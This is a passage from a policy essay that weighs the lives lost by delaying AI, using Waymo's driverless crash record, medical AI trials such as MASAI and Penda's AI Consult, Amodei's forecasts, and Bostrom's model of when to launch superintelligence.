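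Templeton instead recommends "aggressive development/deployment with reasonable prudence". He grants that few people judge such choices by the number of deaths alone, and that deaths in testing would bring no benefit if nobody ever built a car that drives better than people.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that taking more risks speeds up deployment. Uber's project, which Templeton called reckless, had to stop all testing after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. Uber sold the project in 2020. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which Templeton thought had probably not been aggressive enough, went on to build up a long driverless record. Waymo also had a great deal of money, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect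 of caution. But on this evidence, a company that takes more risks with the public may well deploy its vehicles later, or not at all.

### The safety record of driverless taxis

American operators don't have to publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver. Waymo does so voluntarily, so the best evidence is about that one company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

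The company counts all the crashes in the reports that federal regulators require, regardless of who was at fault. It compares them with police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Dense streets have more crashes, so the company gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to account for the about 32 per cent that are never reported to the police. The approximate counts below are derived from the percentages and differences that the company publishes.

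| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The count includes only three serious crashes, and Waymo leaves a case out when it can't get the police report in time. The count could therefore be missing one or two, but with five serious crashes the reduction would still be 91 per cent.

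Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, than in Los Angeles (2.49) or Phoenix (1.95). The Bay Area accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so an error in the San Francisco benchmark would distort the total. Leaving out the Bay Area lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to 73 per cent.

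The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached similar results in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026). It used federal crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure. Results for all police-reportable crashes varied widely by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The figures for single cities are uncertain because the whole comparison rests on 64 driverless crashes,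 according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

The newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference in injury claims, although some critics suspect that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing national fleet flatters the company. The insurance study that R Street cited, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims, also compared Waymo with people driving recent models with modern driver-assistance features. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

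Another suspicion is that Waymo has fewer injury crashes partly because its cars often have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) found that the company's cars carry no passenger on nearly half the miles they now drive in California. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Since airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes have, empty cars can explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

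### Did the cars need mass deployment to improve?

Waymo's safety record is directly relevant to the assumption behind the RAND result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers by Waymo researchers. The first found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles, and the second found 79 per cent fewer over 56.7 million. The company's latest figure is 82 per cent. The reduction has barely changed since the first comparison, although mileage has grown 38-fold.

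These are running totals, and the service has moved into new cities, so they may hide some improvement. Waymo had also spent years on public roads with safety drivers before removing them, and nobody has shown that testing on private tracks would have improved the software as much. But most of the improvement came while the fleet was still tiny. Waymo's vehicles became very safe without the wide use that Kalra and Groves thought vehicles would need.

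In the RAND example, a demand for near perfection delays sales by 20 years. Waymo began driverless rides in late 2017, and by the end of 2023 its cars were having 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A rule requiring 75 per cent fewer would have delayed the service by about six years at most, and the company was running only small trials in those years anyway. Early release would still save lives, since a vehicle that is safer than human drivers does so from its first day. But the headline figure of half a million lives depends on the 20-year delay, and the delay would have been far shorter, at least for Waymo.

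### From injuries to deaths

The formula for delay cost calls for deaths, and the record contains hardly any. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American death rate as 1.13 per 100 million miles in 2018 and 1.34 in 2022. At those rates, the number of people who would have died over Waymo's mileage with human drivers is:

low estimate: 271.3 million × 1.13 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3.1

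high estimate: 271.3 million × 1.34 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3.6

So Waymo's cars, which have driven the most driverless miles in the country, could have prevented three or four deaths at most. This estimate uses national rates, which include freeways and country roads, so the true figure for city streets may differ somewhat, but it would still be far too small for a reliable comparison. If human drivers average 3.4 deaths over a given distance, they will have one or none about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The company accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to test their effect on deaths. If they do prevent 80 per cent of deaths, the effect should begin to show at roughly twice the present mileage.

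Until then, any claim about lives saved is an inference from injuries. That inference is reasonable because the reduction is greater for serious injuries than for minor ones, and exceeds 90 per cent in collisions at intersections and with pedestrians, which kill many people. More direct evidence comes from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, although Waymo ran these itself. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

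An 80 per cent reduction in deaths is a reasonable working guess for city streets, though there are reasons to doubt it, and nobody has the data to make a similar guess for freeways. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission, reviewing research on driver-assistance features such as automatic braking, noted that the estimated benefits shrank as crashes became more severe. Waymo's figures show the opposite so far, but severe crashes tend to happen at high speed, and the company's comparison leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into restricted areas such as construction zones. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

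### Would the 2017 bills have saved many lives?

Frazier and Thierer think earlier deployment would clearly have saved many of the 278,000 people who died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. According to RAND, the House bill of 2017 would have made it easier to exempt vehicles from federal safety standards. Those standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to leave out the steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption, and each exemption covers only 2,500 vehicles a year. The bill would have raised that limit in stages to 100,000. This would have helped companies with unconventional designs but done little for Waymo, which built its record in cars with ordinary controls. Those cars needed no exemption, and no federal rule prevented Waymo from putting tens of thousands of them on the road.

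State rules were more of an obstacle. California did not approve paid driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco until August 2023. But Frazier and Thierer say the bills left the states plenty of room to regulate. If they are right, California could probably have kept deciding who may run a taxi service. In any case, the state was already preparing in June 2018 to allow tests without a human on board, years before companies made much use of the permission.

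The technology limited deployment more than legislation did. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, more than five years after the House passed its bill. By the end of 2024 the total was still about 50 million. Human drivers kill fewer than one person on average over that distance, so even a perfect driverless fleet of that size could not have noticeably reduced the 278,000 deaths.

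Suppose, generously, that the bills had put automated vehicles on 0.1 per cent of all American miles from the first day of 2018, and that the vehicles were as good then as Waymo's are now. With 40,000 deaths a year and a reduction of 80 per cent, the saving is:

40,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 32 lives a year

Automated vehicles doing 0.1 per cent of all driving would have saved about 220 lives over the seven years, or fewer than one in a thousand of the 278,000 people who died. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 0.1 per cent is 3.2 billion miles, about 15 times what Waymo would cover in 2026 at its recent pace of over 4 million miles a week. To save even 10,000 people, the vehicles would have had to do over 4.5 per cent of all driving for the whole period, or nearly 700 times Waymo's present mileage, and no law could have produced a fleet that large in 2018.

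Frazier and Thierer's claim would be stronger if it counted lives saved in later years. If the bills had brought the industry's growth forward by six months, the benefit would be half a year's saving at full scale, or 5,000 to 10,000 lives on Templeton's figures, most of them in the 2030s. This is possible, since clear federal rules might have attracted more investment and companies might have tried more designs. But Frazier and Thierer would have to show that the law was what held the industry back, even though the leading company needed until 2023 to drive its first million miles, and they don't try to. The bills would also have applied to Uber and Cruise, whose cars were not as safe as Waymo's.

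The argument against obstruction is much stronger now that the vehicles exist. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, an essay against Senator Josh Hawley's proposed ban on automated vehicles, bases its case on Waymo's record. Stopping Waymo for a year at its present size would lead directly to about two more deaths, on the working guess of 80 per cent. It would also lead to about 45 more serious-injury crashes, based on the company's own estimate that it prevents one every eight days. If the stop also delayed the fleet's growth by a year, the eventual toll would be far greater.

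### Cheaper ways to save the same people

In *Selling AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), Bailey and Erickson objected that advocates were presenting automated vehicles as the only cure for road deaths. They noted that Tesla, General Motors and the head of Waymo had all cited the world's 1.25 million road deaths a year, as though the vehicles would work everywhere, but most of the companies were designing for roads with clear markings and orderly traffic. In India, which has many road deaths, the chairman of the country's largest carmaker doubted that the technology would work there at all.

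This criticism still applies. The essay about 11 deaths also uses the world total, which works out to 11 road deaths in about five minutes. In the United States, one person dies on the roads about every 13 minutes. The essay ends by claiming that 11 Waymos could have saved the 11 people, yet it concedes that Waymo is far from ready to drive everywhere and that no other maker has shown a comparable record. The larger part of Templeton's sum, which covers the rest of the world, has the same fault.

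Bailey and Erickson mainly object that the comparison leaves out other ways to prevent road deaths. Seat belts, airbags, better road design and laws against drunk driving had brought American deaths down for decades without any AI. Bailey and Erickson point to the "Safe System" approach, in which planners expect people to make mistakes and design roads so that those mistakes don't kill, using roundabouts instead of crossroads, barriers between opposing lanes and lower speeds. In a study of 53 countries, those that had adopted this approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines. Minnesota, an early American adopter, cut its deaths by 40 per cent in ten years. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission reports an estimate that a set of ordinary driver-assistance features could have prevented up to 9,496 deaths in 2016, about a quarter of that year's total.

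Waymo answers that society can have both automated vehicles and other safety measures, because private investors pay for its cars and safer roads would also make its rides safer. It adds that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end collisions, which are only a quarter of all crashes, whereas its cars have fewer crashes of nearly every kind. This is a fair reply to anyone who would hold back the vehicles in order to build roundabouts, but it doesn't help advocates whose totals assume that roads and ordinary cars will stay as dangerous as they are. If other measures halved road deaths, they would also halve the number of lives lost by delaying automated vehicles.

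Kalra and Groves avoided that mistake by varying the safety of ordinary cars in their model, although the example that RAND publicised has road deaths rising in a future without automated vehicles. How much to allow for other measures depends on what the country will actually do. Bailey and Erickson wrote when deaths seemed to be falling again, but the death rate per mile then rose by almost a fifth between 2018 and 2022. The cheaper measures were available throughout, and the United States made too little use of them. A count of lives lost to delay has to use the toll that would actually have occurred, even if better policy could have lowered it.

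### Promised and demonstrated safety

Most of the large estimates rest on the claim that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes. RAND's article makes this claim, and advocates put the figure at 94 per cent. Missy Cummings, an engineer who became senior safety adviser to the federal road safety agency in late 2021, disputes it in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She points out that the agency itself described the driver's error as only "the last event in the crash causal chain" and warned against treating it as the cause. Bad lighting or a badly designed junction may have contributed as much. Removing the driver also introduces new errors, which programmers make long before the crash and which are hard to find. She lists examples from 2021 to 2023: a Pony.ai car that hit a sign, a TuSimple lorry that hit a concrete barrier, and a Cruise taxi that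 ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software misjudged where the bus ended.

Cummings's argument invalidates any estimate that starts from the 94 per cent. It weakens estimates based on measured crash rates less, because those rates already include crashes caused by the software's mistakes. She also wrote that self-driving cars were having about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. In Waymo's later figures, its cars have 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries than human drivers. That is still Waymo's weakest result among the common types of crash, so she had identified a real difficulty.

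Her argument is stronger for failures that a crash rate doesn't capture. When 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's control centre, they blocked a street. Other cars have driven through active fire scenes, and a stopped car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a bad update could cause many crashes in a day, which a good past record would not predict. But a company can also stop or correct the whole fleet quickly. Waymo filed two safety recalls within days of the California freeway ban, although similar incidents had been occurring since May.

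Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, distrusts the published totals. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports his view that the dashboards presenting them can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. The same article notes that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. The count is that high mainly because the federal rules include any physical contact. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour, and the insurance institute's researchers judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 reports they examined described something a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. Koopman's point about unusual failures still holds, because an average over millions of routine miles is little guide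 to rare events such as driving into a construction zone at freeway speed.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the country expects automated vehicles to be flawless while it quietly accepts the deaths that human drivers cause. Some opponents do expect flawless vehicles, but Cummings does not. She calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause, and asks for operating limits, permits and regulators who understand the software. She disagrees with the advocates about who has to produce the evidence.

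The insurance institute agrees with her on that question, even though its results favour Waymo. Its president, David Harkey, said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company volunteers its mileage, and they couldn't calculate one for its competitors. Operators could comply almost immediately with a rule requiring them all to publish their driverless miles, so the rule would barely delay deployment. It would also let regulators hold back an unsafe fleet without holding back the others.

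## Forgone benefits in medical AI

People who complain about delay in medical AI often combine two claims. The first is that regulators hold back tools that already work, and the second is that slower work on frontier AI will postpone cures nobody has found yet. Frazier and Thierer's warning that state bills could delay useful tools covers both without separating them. But researchers have tested existing tools in trials with thousands of patients, whereas the claim about future cures rests on a forecast. A law could also easily cause one kind of delay without the other.

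### Breast screening with AI

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested an alternative in which software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), published in The Lancet, reports the final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

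| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main measure was interval cancers, which are not found at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, but this could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that screening with AI was not much worse than screening with two radiologists. Using AI also cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

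The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of saved lives than it appears. If the software had found the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 per cent. Some of those extra cancers would have been found at the next screening with no harm from the delay, and some might never have caused problems.

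### What a year's delay would cost

MASAI did not measure deaths, so a delay cost needs a further step. The British health service (NHS) performed 1.95 million screening mammograms in 2023–24, according to Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*. In the study *Breast density and breast cancer-specific survival by detection mode*, 23.2 per cent of the women with interval cancers died of breast cancer during follow-up, against 11.9 per cent of the women whose cancers screening had found. If the NHS adopted AI a year later than it could have, the cost would be:

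extra interval cancers: 1.95 million × 0.21 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 410

extra deaths: 410 × (0.232 − 0.119) ≈ 46

These deaths would occur over many years. From the uncertainty in MASAI's result alone, the estimate ranges from about 136 lives lost through the delay to about 70 lives saved by it. British women also wait three years between screenings, which gives interval cancers more time to appear than they had in the trial.

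The difference in death rates is also doubtful. Fast-growing cancers are more likely to surface between screenings, and some would kill even if a radiologist had caught them. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a European review, reports that in some studies the survival advantage of screen-detected cancers shrank or vanished after researchers adjusted for the tumour's size, spread and type. Part of that reduction doesn't count against the figure of 46, because screening helps by finding tumours while they are small. But finding a tumour earlier doesn't change its type, so 46 may still be too high.

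An advocate would be wrong to apply the same death rates to every extra cancer detected. The extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women amount to 2,730 a year in Britain, which would give a far larger figure of about 308 deaths. This assumes that each would otherwise have become an interval cancer, which MASAI's results contradict. Kazman made the same kind of mistake with misoprostol.

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, made this assumption before the final results came out. In their model, AI roughly halves the rate of interval cancers and adds 10.8 years of healthy life per 1,000 women. Hill and Roadevin used a different Swedish trial and estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI adds 0.19 years per 1,000 women. Lyth and colleagues also start screening at 40 and repeat it more often, but that can hardly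 explain a more than fiftyfold difference.

Hill and Roadevin's model gives a higher figure than the estimate of 46 deaths. In it, of 100,000 women whom the NHS invites for screening from the age of 50, 1,506 die of breast cancer if AI replaces one reader, compared with 1,545 under the present system. Each woman gets about seven invitations, and the NHS sends 2.5 million a year, so a year's delay would lead to roughly 140 more deaths. Both estimates are small compared with the roughly 11,000 breast cancer deaths in Britain each year.

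The better argument for speed is about money. In Hill and Roadevin's model, replacing both readers with AI saved the NHS £160 per woman, though the direct health gain was tiny and might have been a loss. For 100,000 women, the saving is £16 million, enough to buy about 800 years of healthy life elsewhere at the model's threshold of £20,000 a year. Requiring two human readers forgoes that benefit. The calculation holds only if the NHS spends the savings on patients, and it relies on a trial in which radiologists also read every mammogram.

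### Are regulators the obstacle?

Regulators do not appear to be delaying the use of Transpara. European and American regulators had cleared the version that Lyth and colleagues modelled, and Linköping University Hospital adopted the software in 2021, the year the MASAI trial began enrolling women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI in Germany's screening programme. In the United States, the FDA had authorised more than a thousand medical devices with AI by 2025, most of them through a route that requires a device to be similar to an existing one but does not require a randomised trial.

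Most of the delay comes from the health services, which have to buy the tools and reorganise work around them. Some of it is deliberate. The British government announced a trial of AI with nearly 700,000 women in 2025, when MASAI's early results were already encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among MASAI's first 80,033 participants, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. But only two years of follow-up could show whether women whose mammograms had only one human reader would later be diagnosed with cancers that a second reader would have caught.

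### An AI assistant in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients there. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green mark if it detects no problem, a yellow one for advice, or a red warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated a sample of 5,666 visits.

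Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues, whose study OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, calculated that the tool would avert treatment errors in 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, so a year's delay would let those errors happen. But when Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

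In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test of patients' health. They randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers with AI, but treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of those officers' patients and 2.0 per cent of the other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one added. Over 400,000 visits, that would mean about 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. Six people died in the trial, far too few to estimate an effect on deaths.

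The tool can help only if clinicians act on its advice. In 1,000 cases with red warnings, experts judged 92 per cent of the advice to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of the cases.

In the earlier study, AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could later see the advice they would have received. This made it possible to identify a patient whom the withheld tool might have saved, which is rare in arguments about delay. The patient, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, died after a visit in which red warnings hidden from the clinician had recommended a closer examination. But an infant in the AI group also died, after red warnings had recommended oxygen. The warnings did not yet display reliably, and nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw them.

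### A tool that arrived too early

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed the model before hospitals began using it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays. In pairs of patients where only one developed sepsis, the model gave that patient the higher risk score 63 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. At the alert threshold the Michigan researchers studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

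A cost-of-delay estimate based on Epic's own figures would have counted many deaths that this model could not prevent. The hospitals could have found this out beforehand by running the model silently, as Penda did, for a few months. Such a check takes little time and can expose a useless model that might otherwise go unnoticed, as a useless drug for a fatal disease might.

### The compressed century

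The claim about undiscovered cures involves far larger numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that "powerful AI" could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". By powerful AI he means a system more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

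Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large number of talented artificial researchers could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that discoveries would then come at least ten times as often.

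On this basis Amodei expects the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan. The cancer forecast goes beyond what compressing a century of progress at the past rate would achieve. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years.

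He expects a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one because cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are scarce, living things are complicated, and laws and habits change slowly. He is more hopeful about clinical trials. In his view they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, and a drug with a large effect needs a much smaller trial. He thinks trials could take about a year from start to finish, and cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

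The statistics support him up to a point, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it by about three quarters. But a more effective drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. Researchers must treat 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's must also last until the disease appears in people who don't take the drug, unless researchers find an early sign that predicts it reliably.

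Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that however good a drug is, somebody still has to recruit 1,000 patients across ten sites, work out what regulators want and ship refrigerated vials to hospitals. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it sees human failings, institutions and laws as greater obstacles than he does. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei too cautious, and saw no reason why AI should stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years.

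Even after approval, a new medicine needs factories, money and distribution to reach patients. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. This counts against Amodei's belief that people generally get to use new medicines once they exist.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Companies have been designing drugs with AI for about a decade, and so far this has saved time mostly before human trials. The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, because AI proposed both the target protein and the molecule to act on it. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says getting from target to candidate drug took about 18 months. Human testing then took years. The mid-stage results, published in June 2025, covered 71 patients treated for 12 weeks. Those on the most effective dose gained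 an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics found it with Schrödinger's simulation software, which relies on physics as well as machine learning. Takeda, which now owns the drug, reported success in late-stage trials in December 2025. Recursion, another AI drug company, abandoned its treatment for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels in May 2025, when longer follow-up didn't confirm early signs of benefit. At the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

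In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the industry average. Of the small number tested in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, only about 40 per cent had passed, which was about average. AI seems to have become good at finding molecules that pass safety trials, but it has not yet been shown to be better than people at choosing the right biological target to cure a disease.

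### How much depends on the next frontier model?

If medicine could get most of these benefits from existing or specialised AI, a slowdown at the frontier would harm few patients. The tools that have done well in trials give this some support. Transpara only reads mammograms, and a better version may not save more lives. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions on past mammograms. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, where better detection matters most, the share was 44.5 per cent for the newer version and 45.0 per cent for the older one. The researchers suggest that accuracy may be near its ceiling and that the remaining difficulty is combining AI with radiologists.

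At Penda, too, the main obstacle was getting people to use the software well. Korom and colleagues write that better models are no longer the critical bottleneck in health AI. In the first month, before Penda began coaching its clinicians, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4 per cent. It later reduced them by 13 per cent with the same underlying model. Penda had chosen a quick model over ones that reason at length, because advice is useless once the patient has left. Slowing the training of new models wouldn't stop health services from putting today's systems to use, which could take years.

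But Penda's tool also shows what would be lost if frontier development slowed. It is a general model, not a specialised medical system, with instructions about Kenyan medicine, and it costs about four cents a patient. The model, GPT-4o, was OpenAI's flagship when it was released in 2024, and a year later it was checking prescriptions in Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and warn against treating their result as a fixed measure of what AI can do. If frontier development had stopped in 2022, they would have had no such tool to test. A slowdown now would delay whatever cheap clinical assistant the next generation of models makes possible.

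Amodei has a more basic objection to separability. His forecast is about a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, invents the methods and directs the experiments. He says the most common misunderstanding of it is to picture AI as a tool for analysing data. He regards AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can beat decades of human effort, but "with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". If he is right, a collection of narrow tools won't produce the compressed century, because people would still have to do the work that limits progress.

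Slow trials do not support the case for separability. If a cure needs two years of discovery and eight years of testing, a one-year delay in discovery still makes it a year late. The delay has no effect only if drugs are already waiting for trials, because a candidate that arrived on time would have had to wait anyway. Slow trials do affect how many cures to expect each year, and therefore how many lives a delay puts at stake.

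Nearly 10 million people die of cancer each year. Amodei forecasts a 95 per cent reduction, and if he is right, delaying it by one year would lead to more than 9 million additional deaths, most of them long after the delay itself. Only the current death toll in this calculation is observed. The 95 per cent is Amodei's guess, and reaching everyone with cancer would require poor countries to get the treatments too.

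A slowdown of a year or two at the frontier would preserve most of the medical benefits measured so far, but most of those that Amodei predicts would come a year or two later, if they come at all. To spare medicine, a slowdown would have to let hospitals use existing models and let companies train specialised ones. This would be difficult because a system that can design a protein to treat a disease may also help somebody design a dangerous one. President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report their largest training runs set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general ones.

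## How long a delay of frontier AI would be worth

Delaying frontier AI would postpone any cures that depend on it, but it might also lower the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares these effects by measuring both in terms of life expectancy. He asks when developers should launch a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. He counts only the interests of existing people, which is called a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work.

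### Launching now or never

The simplest version is a choice between launching at once and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If P is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

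(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, or P < 97%

If AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to stop, the condition is much stricter:

(1 − P) × 60 > 40, or P < 33%

Both limits rise if life is better after the launch. For example, if a year then is worth two of today's years, the 33 per cent rises to 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is the break-even risk if the alternative is never launching, which almost nobody proposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it after a very long delay. Someone who would accept a 97 per cent risk rather than never have the technology could still choose to wait if the risk were 20 per cent and two more years of work would halve it.

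### When to stop waiting

Bostrom therefore adds time. While safety researchers work, the risk of a launch falls, but people go on dying of other causes. Let m be the share of people who die each year before the launch, L their life expectancy after a successful launch, and P(t) the risk of launching after t years. The years of life that a person can expect are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)) × L

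The first term counts the ordinary years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the years it would then bring. Waiting is worthwhile as long as E(t) is rising. Differentiating it, and dividing by L and by the share of people still alive, gives a stopping rule. Keep waiting while:

yearly fall in P > m(1 − P) − 1/L

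The left side is the gain from another year of safety work. On the right, m(1 − P) is the loss from people who die during the year and miss the chance to benefit from a successful launch. The small term 1/L offsets part of that loss, because everyone who survives the year has lived an ordinary year and can still hope for the same L years.

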